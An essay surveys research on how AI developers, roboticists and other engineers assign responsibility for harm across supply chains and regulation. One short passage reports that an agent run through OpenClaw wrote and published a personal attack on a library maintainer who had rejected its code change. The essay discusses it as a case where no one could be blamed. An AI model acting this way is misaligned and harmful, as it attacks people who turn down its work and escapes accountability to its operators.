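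The belief is still only partly accurate, because people upstream can often make a harmful use harder even if they can't prevent it. One interviewee's team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into facial recognition (whose face is it?). A determined customer could still train a recognition model, but with more work. Widder and Nafus want engineers to think about such obstacles instead of asking only whether they have full control.

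Companies that sell AI as an online service have much more control over its use than developers whose software people download and keep. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) explains that the customer's application sends data to a model on the provider's own computers and receives a result. The provider can therefore change the model, rewrite the terms or withdraw the service long after the customer has built a product on it. Engineers at these companies are mistaken if they say that nobody can control what customers do.

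### How far each firm can see

Having this control does not mean knowing how customers use the model. A firm can see only part of its supply chain, and Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of its view the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps the firms one step further on. The chain can also change from moment to moment. For example, a video service may send an image to another company's recognition service only when it detects a face, and the result may trigger an alert in a third system.

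This makes risks hard to assess, because an assessor needs to know both how developers made the model and how people will use it. The provider knows more about how the model was made and the customer knows more about its use, but often nobody knows enough about both.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented hospital case in which a company updates its speech-to-text model. The new version is better overall but worse at transcribing some medical terms when doctors with certain accents dictate them, and the mistakes enter patients' records. Another company's model uses those records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it starts to miss patients at high risk. Several hospitals stop using the sepsis model. The company that made it may not know that the speech model exists, and the speech company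 may not know that its update did any damage. A hospital that switches to a different sepsis model may get the same errors from the same records. Each firm can sincerely blame another, which produces what the paper calls a "nobody's fault" environment. The researchers did no interviews or fieldwork, so the case shows how such ignorance could arise but not how often it does.

AI is also less modular than engineers tend to assume. When a firm trains a bought model further on its own data, the two blend, and nobody can easily trace a fault to one or the other. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) shows through analysis and experiments that explanations of a model's predictions become less faithful as the supply chain behind it gets longer and wider. In hiring, a program that extracts information from CVs may show no bias by itself but still contribute to discrimination once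 an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*). An engineer who has tested her own part carefully therefore has limited grounds for thinking that the whole product is safe.

### People who build and use AI agents

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who build agents, systems that use general-purpose language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they thought lay outside their role. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and held the organisation responsible if the agent's behaviour was not reproducible. Another wanted a security flaw fixed in a tool their agent relied on, but had no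 authority over the tool. The team that owned it did not regard the flaw as a priority, so the developer's team had to find a way around it.

These boundaries appear to have been mostly between teams at one company, so responsibility can be split even without separate firms or contracts. The figure of 15 may be low for developers in general, because the researchers recruited only people who had already worked on the risks of agents. It could also be high, because everyone worked for the same employer, which may have unusually many teams contributing to each product.

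AI agents also complicate the habit of leaving safety to users. One IBM developer called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it did not work well. Another thought it wrong to fire an employee for an agent's mistake. Software engineers are now users too, since many rely on agents to write code. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), the terms of service of coding assistants make the developer accountable for checking the assistant's output. This puts the engineer in the same position as the doctor or factory worker whom other engineers expect to catch their software's errors.

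Sometimes there is no identifiable user either. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. After a maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected a change offered by an agent, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The person running the agent remained unidentified for more than a week, so the only visible culprit was a program that nobody could meaningfully punish. OpenClaw's licence also disclaims liability for what the software does.

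### What makes engineers look further

Some of the engineers in the 27 interviews did worry about harm beyond their own module, often because of reputation. One interviewee's company had cancelled a contract after news reports that the customer was using his team's software unethically. He thought owners act when public opinion threatens profits. Others worried about their own reputations. One found it hard to answer when people outside work asked whether a job in AI meant helping drones to kill people. He worked on a general-purpose framework, but he could not deny that militaries had used AI that way.

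Concern for users also led a team developing a body scanner to hold sessions where they imagined how someone might have a bad experience with it. They scanned themselves and told one another how they felt about the results. One member credited these conversations to trust among colleagues, not to anything the company did.

In one case, a client wanted software to track the movements of garment workers, who would not be its users. An engineer looked through the client's videos and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the software would record their rest as time spent doing nothing. Inspecting the data was part of her job, but the division of labour meant that most of her colleagues would not have seen this. Even after she saw the problem, her team did not openly refuse the project, but kept giving it low priority until the client withdrew.

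Neither concern for reputation nor care for users reliably protects people. Concern for reputation helps mainly where journalists or customers are likely to notice harm, and a company that cares about its users may care mostly about those who pay. In the garment workers' case, the paying customer would have been their employer, who would have been satisfied.

### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus base their remedies on "located accountability", an idea that the anthropologist Lucy Suchman set out in 2002. Suchman wanted designers to see developing a system as "entry into the networks of working relations" around it. She criticised the view that they make a device, hand it over and have no further relationship with the people it affects. On her account, nobody in the network sees everything, so each person is responsible for what she can see from her own position and for her dealings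 with the people who can see the rest.

This requires less of an engineer than a checklist under which she must foresee every misuse, but more than a job description limited to her own module. The translation engineer, for instance, could not have predicted every use of his demonstration, but he knew he had not dealt with bias. He could have told the next engineer that and asked how she planned to use the demonstration.

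The researchers propose three ways of putting the idea into practice:

- **Keep the modules and improve the paperwork.** A model card, a short document on what a model is for and where it fails, would travel with the model, and each firm would add what it had learned. Managers would decide who fills in which part. This is easy to adopt, but harms that fit into nobody's part would still be left to regulators, journalists and academics.
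- **Strengthen the links between firms.** Customers would ask how a supplier obtained its data and what it paid the people who labelled them, and would write the answers into contracts. Buyers of physical goods already ask such questions.
- **Give up modularity.** Developers would build each system with the people it affects. The anthropologist Mary Gray and her colleagues met community health workers in North Carolina every week for 19 months, and less often for another six, to create a patient intake form.

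Nobody has tested these remedies against one another. The first could easily fail, because some of the interviewees' teams already gave model cards and ethics forms to contractors, who knew less about the work. The third is hard to imagine for a language model with millions of users. Stronger links look the most promising, since they bring the information to someone who needs it and can refuse to buy. But they depend on bargaining power, and Cobbe and colleagues note that large AI providers typically offer small customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts.

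### Profit, hierarchy or excuse?

Engineers might see harm as someone else's job for reasons that have little to do with modularity, most obviously profit. One of the 27 interviewees feared that raising ethics with every customer would drive more of them away. At IBM, 22 of the 35 developers said that reducing risks added to engineering costs, and 10 said that it competed with business priorities. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers deliberately arrange supply chains to keep control of the technology while disclaiming legal responsibility for it. If so, the profit motive is partly why the supply chain is divided, and modularity is not an entirely separate cause.

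Profit can't be the whole explanation, because the 27 interviewees included four university researchers and seven open-source contributors. The man with the "potentially endless" procedure was an academic. Academics do have rewards of their own, and one said that conference audiences want to see results and don't ask about ethical steps. Profit also led a company to drop the customer in the news. The hospital case helps to separate the effects of profit from those of divided knowledge. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues reason that if one firm owned every part of the system, it could find and repair the fault more easily, but it would have little incentive to admit the fault or compensate anyone.

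Other remarks suggest that engineers see harm as someone else's job because of their place in a hierarchy. One engineer did no ethics work because nobody "from the top" had given him time for it. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. The Australian practitioners who said that clients and employers set the limits of their work made a similar complaint. But hierarchy is a poor explanation for the technical lead, who welcomed his distance from customers, and for volunteers on open-source projects.

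Engineers may also say harm is someone else's job because it is convenient. Widder and Nafus thought that the translation engineer and others spoke as if they were stating facts, not making excuses. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since people can sincerely believe what suits them. The interviewees also tended to describe their own decisions as if nobody had made them. Nguyen and colleagues, who analysed 27 other interviews with technical, legal and social experts on AI, conclude that long supply chains make it easier to shift blame. One machine-learning engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, imagining one saying "I am just using someone else's component". But Nguyen and colleagues based this conclusion on a count of passages in which experts or earlier papers asserted the link, and they draw partly on Widder and Nafus. Their result shows that the belief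 is common among experts but doesn't establish that it is true.

Theory also gives reason to doubt that modular code must divide responsibility. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that where someone has to review, sign off on and later defend an AI system's output, a firm may keep all those tasks together even if the software connects to other firms' modules. If so, modularity makes it easier to disown harm, but whether people do so depends on what others demand of them.

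The interviews are most convincing on why a conscientious engineer might not notice a harm. They can't show how much each cause contributes, because none of the researchers compared similar engineers under different conditions. An experiment inside a large company could measure this by changing one condition at a time for randomly chosen teams.

| Explanation | What the company changes | Result that would support it |
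|---|---|---|
| Modularity | It tells engineers who will use their part, and on whom | They test more for harm without extra money, time or authority |
| Profit | It pays teams for the cost of testing and delay | They test more without learning anything new about the use |
| Hierarchy | It lets engineers delay a release | They use the power, including when the delay costs sales |
| Excuse | It makes blame for later harm more likely | They describe their role as smaller, but still claim credit for good uses |

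The company would have to measure hours of testing, faults reported and releases delayed, rather than how concerned engineers say they are. It should also try some changes together, since an engineer may do little if she learns about the garment workers but has no time to act, or has time but never sees the videos. Comparing engineers across firms would be harder. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls the evidence on how firms in these chains depend on one another relatively underdeveloped.

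### Where the regulator stands

Regulators are usually outside the chain and see even less of it than its members do. A common solution is to make one party responsible. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) reports that regulators argue responsibility for an agent should lie with the organisation that deploys it, not with the model's vendor. Practitioners reply that these organisations struggle to oversee every agent and every decision.

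New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force since July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. It places no duties on vendors, who can cite trade secrets and decline to take part. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. Weak enforcement may explain some of that. Still, a vendor's engineer who leaves it to the city to deal with bias is relying on a regulator that relies on employers, who depend on the vendor for information.

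*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the party with the legal duty may not know about a risk: the supplier may keep it confidential, the supplier may not know about it either, or it may arise only when several firms' technologies interact. Making suppliers disclose more would help only with the first. To find the other risks, somebody has to test the assembled system in use, and the regulator has to decide who should do this.

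European data protection law offers one way to divide responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues report that the EU's highest court has held several parties responsible for the same chain of data processing, and that it considers who actually has influence, regardless of the contract terms. They criticised the draft AI Act for doing the opposite in some cases. A customer that used an AI service for a new purpose could have become responsible for how the provider had trained the model, which the customer could not check. The Act as passed requires makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the firms that build on them.

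Regulators also affect which harms engineers notice. Nearly half of the 27 interviewees in Widder and Nafus's study mentioned privacy laws or similar rules in their industry or company, and 11 of the 35 IBM developers ranked risks partly by the legal or financial consequences of breaking the rules. This attention can be narrow. Widder and Nafus's interviewees found it easiest to discuss privacy and bias, which laws and well-known scandals had already turned into defined tasks. One of them, who did AI research for the military, wanted more discussion of measurable bias in weapons software but was less concerned about whom his customers would choose as targets.

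## Do roboticists divide responsibility differently?

People who build robots seem to accept more responsibility for physical injury than people who build software do, but they pass on other responsibilities in much the same way as other AI practitioners. One reason to expect the difference over injury is that factory machines have injured people for two centuries, and lawmakers made preventing those injuries a routine engineering task long before anyone tried to do the same for bias or privacy.

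### Injury as an ordinary engineering duty

A company that sells an industrial robot in the European Union must put a CE mark on it, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. For machines, most of those requirements come from a 2006 directive, which requires the manufacturer to assess risks and address them in a fixed order. Engineers first try to design hazards out, for example by making a robot arm lighter or slower. They then put guards or sensors around any hazards that remain, and they may rely on warnings and training only after that. Technical standards supply the details. For example, ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 international specification for robots that work next to people, limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. These rules make it clear to engineers that preventing injuries is part of their job.

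For *Toward a pragmatic and social engineering ethics* (2019), Sorenson spent five months with the people developing a robotic cell (a self-contained robot workstation) for Danish industry. They included mechanical engineers, programmers, factory managers and system integrators, who fit robots into a production line. The engineer who oversaw all robot development at his institute told her that ethics was something you mark off as not relevant, and he mimed ticking a box. In his view, a machine was ethical if it met the safety regulations and earned its CE mark. A software engineer said the main question was whether the cell was safe to use: "If there is something safety-related, we have to change it. And we do."

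Few of the AI practitioners in the earlier interviews accepted a duty so plainly. The Danish engineers also deferred to regulation, but they took from it a list of harms that they had to prevent themselves, whereas the US health-care team went ahead because it expected federal law to prevent the harm it had noticed. The engineers' approach is reassuring about injury, but less so about anything the list leaves out. The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe and a co-author agree that a factory is less morally charged than a hospital, but they insist that every field in which people use robots raises new ethical issues.

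### What the Danish engineers left to others

One robotics engineer on the project said that "pride and social interaction" were not things the team considered. Apart from safety, the engineers associated ethics mainly with job losses, and they thought automation protected jobs by keeping companies competitive. Several also thought the time for ethics was at the very start, when somebody decides whether to build the robot at all, which happened before they joined a project.

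Sorenson then told them about robots that had made work worse for people, and they gave their own examples. One engineer had heard about a shipyard where a robot took over welding T-shaped pipe joints. Welders had earned extra for this difficult job, and they sabotaged the robot. Another engineer had automated typing measurements into a machine that bends sheet metal. Three years later the workers were still typing the numbers by hand, because they felt that this part of the job used their skill. Both engineers acknowledged that thinking about the workers beforehand might have prevented the trouble.

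This did not change their view of who was responsible. "Of course I would feel bad, but I wouldn't feel responsible," said a system integrator. A consultant would have liked to avoid projects that cost people their jobs, but doubted that refusing would help if a colleague took over. According to Sorenson, the software developers pointed to the integrators, the integrators to the factory manager who was buying the cell, and the manager to the government. The only remark she quotes about government is from an integrator, who reasoned that the government wants more robots, knows what they will do to society and is therefore "somehow responsible". That integrator was blaming the government for promoting robots, which is different from expecting it to regulate them.

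Sorenson also watched the engineers work, which few researchers on this subject have done. The engineers described an orderly process in which someone makes the important decisions early. In practice they kept reopening small ones, such as which lights would show operators what the cell was doing. They discussed these choices in terms of how the cell functioned, not how it would affect the operators. They therefore had many more opportunities to consider the operators than they thought. Sorenson studied a single project and openly wants ethnographers to have a role in robot design, but that interest doesn't account for what she saw in the meetings.

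The engineers may also have misjudged what the law requires of them. One said that if the machine gave an operator a bad day, the responsibility lay with the customer who had specified and bought it. Yet the 2006 directive requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's "psychological stress" to the minimum possible and to avoid letting the machine set the pace of work, so at least part of the operator's bad day is the manufacturer's legal concern. The engineers most likely overlooked this requirement because it is vague. ISO/TS 15066 gives engineers a pressure limit to test against, but the directive sets no such limit for stress.

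### Who counts as affected

Sorenson's article comes from REELER, an EU-funded project on how robot makers take account of the people their robots affect. According to the project's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, REELER's researchers conducted 160 interviews and studied 11 types of robot in 13 European countries. They found a clear gap between the people who fund and develop robots and the people who have to live or work with them.

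REELER's slide deck *Policy Recommendations for Responsible Robotics* describes an "inner circle of robotics" made up of developers, the funders and regulators who set the terms, and experts from the industry that will buy the robot. It groups people outside this circle by their distance from the robot. With a rehabilitation robot, the patient is the end user. A nurse or relative who helps the patient use it is "directly affected". A physiotherapist whose work the robot makes unnecessary is "distantly affected" and may never touch it.

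Developers often hear about these people from a spokesperson, such as a manager or a municipality that wants to introduce the robot. Cathrine Hasse, the anthropologist who led REELER, says in CORDIS's *Analysing impact of robotics on daily working life* that her team visited hospitals and found many problems that nobody had considered during design. Designers of robotic exoskeletons, for example, tended to overlook the nurses who would have to strap patients into them.

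These distinctions expose a weakness in the claim that workers' welfare is the customer's problem. The customer is the hospital, which may want the exoskeleton precisely because it saves staff time. Machine-safety law has a similar gap. It protects anybody within reach of a dangerous part, so it covers the nurse if the exoskeleton could trap her fingers. It does much less about the extra work of strapping patients in, and nothing about the physiotherapist's job. Many of the people a robot films or obstructs on a city pavement are not users either. In *Responsible Service Robots*, van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues (2025) advise designers of urban robots to bring in users' perspectives to help meet ethical and legal standards, but that would not necessarily include passers-by.

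REELER proposes a new profession of "alignment experts" to represent affected people during design. Its summaries describe general patterns but don't count how many developers overlooked which people, so they are better evidence that developers overlook affected people than of how widespread the problem is.

### A philosopher in the robotics laboratory

Social robots are built to talk, gesture and keep people company, and their developers think about a wider range of harms. *Integrative Robo-Ethics* (Fleres, Veling and colleagues, 2023) reports what a philosopher learned by joining these developers. He spent three months in a British laboratory in 2017 and more than three in a French one in 2018, sharing the workspace and taking part in experiments. In 2019 he visited two Italian laboratories for a day each.

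Early on he noticed that many roboticists knew little about the rules that the European Parliament was considering for them, so at each site he gave a seminar on the draft before handing out a questionnaire. Mady Delvaux, a member of the Parliament, had presented the draft in May 2016. It proposed a register of "smart robots", an EU robotics agency and a voluntary code of conduct for engineers. Its most controversial idea was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in law, which would be liable for damage they caused. The Parliament adopted a resolution based on the draft in February 2017, just before the philosopher arrived in Britain. In all, 57 people answered the questionnaire, from master's students to full professors, and three-quarters of them called themselves robotics researchers.

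| Question (paraphrased) | Yes | No | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had you heard of the draft before the seminar? | 42% | 56% | 2% |
| Have you met ethical dilemmas in developing robots? | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| Can social robots pose real risks to people? | 47% | 39% | 14% |

The questionnaire also asked whether, and to what extent, programmers are responsible for the behaviour of the robots they program. Sixty-two percent, or about 35 people, called it a shared responsibility. Fifteen percent, about nine people, placed it more on themselves than on anyone else. Fleres and colleagues present these as answers about liability, but the question didn't separate legal liability from blame or from the duty to prevent harm. A respondent could have meant that a court should divide the damages, or that several people should test the robot. The figures also don't show with whom the 62% wanted to share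 responsibility. Even with a random sample of this size, the 62% figure could be off by about 13 percentage points, and this sample may not be representative because it came from laboratories willing to host a philosopher.

Fleres and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the first row of the table that practitioners mostly pay attention only to the technical side. Someone can be unaware of a parliamentary draft with no legal force and still know the law that applies to her robot. They also consider it high that a third had met ethical dilemmas, since dilemmas ought to be exceptional, but the true rate could be even higher. Before Sorenson prompted them, the Danish engineers would probably have answered "no" as well, although one of them had heard about the welders who lost pay to a robot.

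### Four attitudes to ethics

Fleres and colleagues sort the written answers about ethics into four positions:

- Ethics is irrelevant, because robots pose no real risk or are no riskier than other machines.
- Ethics is useful, because people will not accept robots without it.
- Ethics is essential, because robots can invade privacy, isolate people or cause other harm.
- Ethics applies to robotics because people should behave ethically in everything they do.

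A respondent with the pseudonym Erik took the first position, writing that if industry develops social robots, the law will regulate their behaviour, and that if they remain a research field, they can never be a real risk. On this view, a researcher has nothing to prevent while the robot is in the laboratory, and prevention is someone else's responsibility once it leaves. But a company that turns the robot into a product will inherit the researcher's design choices, and much of the law Erik was counting on did not yet exist.

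Daily experience may make his view feel natural, since it is hard to think of a machine as dangerous when you spend your days helping it to function. After a year of fieldwork in an engineering laboratory, Xu and Hauser, in *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy*, describe the robot there as often "a helpless, even pathetic, figure" that its makers looked after with care. Another respondent, "Yvonne", asked how a robot that can only talk could be a risk compared with an automated 36-ton truck, which is a fair point if risk means injury.

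Respondents who took the third position were thinking of other harms. "Victoria" feared that a person's social circle might shrink to that person and a robot, and "Ellie" feared that children used to robotic friends would find human ones annoying. "John" disagreed, saying that social robots can connect people, for instance in autism treatment. This kind of harm also shows what is wrong with valuing ethics only because it wins acceptance, since users who have become too attached to a robot accept it most readily.

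The article doesn't report how many people held each position, and "Mary" appears under three of the four. As in the interviews with health-care developers, the categories seem more useful for classifying remarks than people.

Fleres and colleagues also cite Karolina Zawieska, a robotics scholar who took part in REELER, on why some roboticists avoid ethics altogether. She says that most engineers don't consider ethical concerns relevant enough to their research, and that their education didn't include ethics. Both reasons fit the Danish engineers, who had taken courses on safety, regulations and legal issues but none on ethics. The first reason is a weaker fit for the laboratories that Fleres and colleagues visited, where many people wrote that ethics was essential or even urgent.

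### Wanting rules but not trusting the people who write them

Many of the 57 respondents wanted binding rules. "Jason" pointed out that ethics isn't voluntary in social or biological science and asked why robotics should be different. Fleres and colleagues think most practitioners would accept a compulsory code of conduct, though they give no figure. Yet many respondents also thought policymakers knew too little about robots to write such a code, and Yvonne accused policymakers of basing decisions on science fiction.

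She had some grounds for this. The draft treated the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's short stories as directed at designers, producers and operators. Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar who analysed the draft for the Parliament, objected that these laws were a literary device and far too vague to serve as real laws. Respondents also called the code of conduct vague. Fleres and colleagues attributed this partly to the roboticists' unfamiliarity with ethics, in which principles are general by nature. But Yvonne asked good questions about who would enforce the code and whether "mean no harm" allows a robot to kill a terrorist. An engineer used to pressure limits in a standard could reasonably expect answers. It is unclear how many of these objections were the respondents' own, because the seminar had pointed out weaknesses in the draft just before they filled in the questionnaire.

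Roboticists can support regulation while distrusting regulators if they want the rules to apply to other people. "Vincent" would have welcomed regulation of military drones, but he feared that a badly defined code would only hold back research. He wanted the state to control what others do with robots and leave researchers largely alone. Similarly, the nanoscientists surveyed in 2011 favoured freedom of research and blamed misuse on the people who committed it. Other respondents wanted politicians to regulate with experts' help. De Pagter (2023) also argues that policymakers and technical experts should work out the ethics of robots together. This would help counter science-fiction ideas about robots and give the people who have to follow the rules a part in writing them.

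If policymakers really are too ignorant to write good rules, engineers can't count on future rules to prevent harm, so they have more reason to prevent it themselves. The respondents did not draw this conclusion from their distrust of policymakers.

### Robots that people are meant to like

In *What Norms Are Social Robots Reflecting?*, Tanqueray and Larsson (2023) asked what guides developers when they know of no rule. Tanqueray observed the week-long online 2021 conference on human-robot interaction and interviewed three developers from industry. None of them knew of any law or guideline that informed their designs except the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. One said it made her research harder. Another joked that it was the reason for a button on his robot whose purpose he didn't know.

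The developers relied on one another instead of following rules. They shared code, looked to the conference for solutions and, especially during the pandemic, tested robots on their colleagues. When they needed knowledge of a field such as medicine, they asked the professionals in charge of it, although one team designing a hospital robot also asked the children. Tanqueray and Larsson warn that developers who copy each other's solutions may also copy each other's blind spots. One conference speaker made the same criticism.

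Some developers were not content with this freedom. One found it odd that only roboticists, engineers and computer scientists were discussing these questions, and wanted more lawyers involved. Another compared herself to a doctor and noted that doctors have strict regulations, which also guide them. Both were asking for help with decisions they already had to make, rather than leaving those decisions to a future law.

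Tanqueray and Larsson attribute the reliance on colleagues mostly to a lack of formal legal rules. Three interviews can't establish that, and developers may not know the rules that apply. The button suggests this, since somebody had evidently read a law and acted on it. A safety feature can protect users even if the programmer doesn't understand it, but a programmer who doesn't know what the law covers can't tell which harms remain her responsibility.

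More guidance would not necessarily help either. Britain has had a voluntary standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, since 2016. It covers injury as well as matters such as privacy, deception and over-reliance on robots, but a team at the conference reported that it matched neither how roboticists work nor what users consider an ethical robot. In *Enabling Digitalization in Modular Robotic Systems Integration* (2024), a roboticist working on factory automation asks where the laws on robots are. The writer knows of no project on the social effects of more efficient production lines and adds, "I do hope that the societal consequences will be considered", but does not say who should consider them.

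### Rescue drones and the incident commander

In *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (Battistuzzi, Grassi and Sgorbissa, 2024), 21 first-year doctoral students in Genoa worked through an online story about a drone engineer at an earthquake site. A private company has paid for the drones and wants to see them used in a real rescue, although they still have battery and usability problems. Twenty students saw an ethical problem, and all 20 mentioned safety or the risk of harm, but only four mentioned the company's influence.

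Later in the story, the rescue commander asks whether landing on water makes failure more likely, and the engineer admits having little experience with it. Of the 13 students whose version included this scene, four saw no ethical problem. One reasoned that the commander now knew the pros and cons and could decide. Another also left the decision to the commander, but only after the engineer had honestly explained the harms, the benefits and the chance of success. A student who did see a problem called giving accurate and verifiable information a "moral obligation".

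Medical software developers who name the clinician as the safeguard divide responsibility similarly. However, two of these students also said what the engineer owes the person who decides, which makes it much easier to defend leaving the decision to that person. A third student objected that even an honest engineer could not tell the commander enough, because nobody had tested the drones properly.

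The students' focus on safety is weak evidence about roboticists in general. The scenario mentioned the drones' unsolved problems, and students were told what an ethical issue was before they were asked to find one. When a later scene raised civilians' privacy, ten students responded that it must be preserved. The students were also judging a fictional engineer's choices and did not risk disappointing a funder of their own.

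### How far the contrast with software holds

Where machine-safety law applies, preventing physical injury is an ordinary engineering duty, and the Danish project shows engineers treating it as one. The evidence does not support the broader claim that roboticists take responsibility and software engineers don't. Harms outside machine-safety law are treated differently from one another. Privacy has its own law, which even developers who knew no other rule could name. The Danish engineers were familiar with concerns about jobs but thought that whoever ordered the robot had already dealt with them. Some makers of social robots worried about people becoming attached to the robots, but attachment has no set limit, as pressure does, and no one is obviously in charge of it.

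Some software developers divide responsibility in the same way. The respondents in Vakkuri and colleagues' study also thought of harm mainly as physical injury, and the one at a strictly regulated health-care firm believed that the rules already covered ethics, much like the Danish engineer who mimed ticking a box. This suggests that the division depends less on whether people build robots than on whether they work under detailed safety rules.

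None of these researchers asked robot and software engineers the same questions, so the two groups can't be compared directly. The Danish project comes closest, because its programmers and mechanical engineers worked on the same machine. The claims that the team always fixes safety problems and that the operator's bad day was the customer's responsibility both came from software engineers.

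## When is it reasonable to leave safety to regulators?

The Danish engineers had good reason to rely on the CE mark to address the risk of injury, but engineers have much less reason to rely on the law when no rule covers their product.

### The case for deference

Airbags can injure people who sit too close to them, as very short drivers often have to. Coeckelbergh (2006), in *Regulation or Responsibility?*, imagines a designer who accepts this because airbags improve road safety overall. The designer has no special knowledge of whether short people should bear an extra risk for everyone else's benefit. Van de Poel and Royakkers (2011), in the textbook *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering*, point out that engineers know no more than other people about which risks are acceptable. Engineers who impose their own answer are also being paternalistic, since they decide for others what is good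 for them. Unlike legislators, engineers are not elected, so voters cannot replace them if they choose badly.

Regulators can also do things that no single engineer or firm can. A rule binds a company's competitors too, so a safer product doesn't have to lose sales to cheaper, more dangerous ones. Regulators and standards bodies can collect evidence on accidents from a whole industry, while a firm knows mainly about its own. Coeckelbergh lists this stored experience as an advantage of detailed codes, and adds that regulation sets a minimum that everyone must meet.

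These are all arguments for deferring to a decision that a regulator has already made. A bill that has not passed does not yet express the will of the public, bind competitors or record lessons from accidents. An engineer who leaves a question to future law needs a different argument, such as that harm is unlikely before the law arrives, or that any harm done by then can be reversed.

### The coolant that could burn

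Even where rules exist, engineers can't leave every value judgement to someone else. The search for a new refrigerator coolant, which van de Poel (2001) describes in *Investigating Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, shows why. Household refrigerators had commonly used CFC 12 since the 1930s, but it damages the ozone layer, and after a 1987 international treaty manufacturers needed a replacement. The engineers generally saw their task as technical. Governments and safety codes had set the requirements, including that a coolant must not be flammable, and the engineers had to find the chemical that met them best.

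No chemical fully met all the requirements. The main candidates were small hydrocarbon molecules in which chlorine or fluorine atoms replace some of the hydrogen. More chlorine tends to mean more damage to the ozone layer, more fluorine tends to mean more global warming, and more hydrogen makes the chemical easier to burn. Two engineers at the US National Bureau of Standards drew a diagram of these properties and marked a region of acceptable compounds. In drawing that region, they decided how much warming to accept in exchange for a lower risk of fire, though the diagram looked like a technical result. Much of the industry settled on HFC 134a, which does not burn easily but warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. HFC 134a also suited the chemical companies, which could patent parts of its production.

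In 1992 Greenpeace and Foron, a manufacturer in the former East Germany, collected more than 50,000 orders for a refrigerator that used flammable hydrocarbons. Within months the main German manufacturers switched to isobutane, one of these hydrocarbons, and that December the German authorities certified Foron's refrigerator as safe. According to Van de Poel and Royakkers, the rule against flammable coolants dated from a time when refrigerators held much more coolant, and tests showed that the small amount in a modern refrigerator was very unlikely to explode. Engineers who followed the rule were relying on a judgement that had made sense for older refrigerators.

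Van de Poel concludes that engineers cannot fully separate technical work from ethical choices. Somebody with technical knowledge has to turn "safe" and "clean" into measurements, and different measurements can favour different products. But he thinks the people a technology affects should have a say in its design, and that where this is impractical, engineers should answer to them for the decision.

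### Normal and radical design

How much judgement the rules leave to engineers depends partly on the product. In normal design, engineers keep a product's established working principle and form, while in radical design they change at least one of these. In *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, Van Gorp and Van de Poel compare four Dutch projects, which Van Gorp studied by observing design teams, reading their documents and interviewing engineers. Two were normal designs (the pipes and pressure vessels of a chemical plant, and an arched bridge in Amsterdam) and two were radical (an ultralight car and a lightweight truck trailer).

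The engineers working on the pipes and the bridge settled most safety questions by following a regulative framework, which consists of the laws and technical standards for a type of product and their official interpretations. The people who wrote the framework had already made moral judgements, such as those about how strong a bridge has to be. An engineer who follows the framework without thinking about ethics still builds those judgements into the bridge, and the public has reason to trust the result because a legitimate process produced the rules.

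But both frameworks had gaps. European law required a risk analysis for the pressure vessels but did not define which accidents to consider, so the engineers used company standards, or asked the customer or the certifying body. The bridge's arches were shallow enough for people to climb, and no rule covered whether the designers should prevent this.

Radical designers lose much more of this support, because detailed rules often assume the usual product. A rule about "the stress in the material" makes sense for steel, but the different parts of a composite material carry different stresses. The aim of the rule still applies, but the designers have to work out for themselves how to achieve it. Van Gorp and Van de Poel argue that this increases the designers' moral responsibility.

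Van de Poel and Royakkers, adapting a list by the philosopher Armin Grunwald, give five conditions for simply following a framework:

- It covers all the relevant decisions.
- It does not contradict itself.
- It is clear how it applies to the situation at hand.
- It is morally acceptable.
- People follow it in practice.

Grunwald had asked whether the people involved accept the framework, not whether it is morally acceptable. The coolant case shows why the change matters, since the engineers accepted the rule against flammable coolants and environmental groups did not. Few real frameworks would fully meet all five conditions. *Ethical issues in engineering design*, 4TU.Ethics' summary of Van Gorp's research, describes parts of the frameworks for normal design as inconsistent and ambiguous. The conditions are more useful when an engineer applies them to one decision at a time. For example,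 the engineers designing the pressure vessels could follow a standard on material strength and still have to decide for themselves which accidents to prepare for.

### The trailer and the cyclist

The trailer's designers did not use all the rules available to them. Their company was studying whether it could build a light sand trailer from fibre-reinforced plastic, with a new loading and unloading system. More than half of the team had master's degrees in aerospace engineering, and the company knew a lot about lightweight structures. The engineers considered a trailer safe if it would not fail during use, and they felt responsible only for preventing such failures.

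The team took only the maximum weights and heights from the rules for ordinary trailers. Those rules cover much more, including turning circles and the guards that keep cyclists and pedestrians from going under the wheels, but the team considered the rest irrelevant to its task and decided not to study it. Nobody at the company had experience with traffic safety, so the team had no norms of its own to use instead. Yet it was deciding where to put the heavy and stiff parts, which determines what hits a cyclist or a car in a collision.

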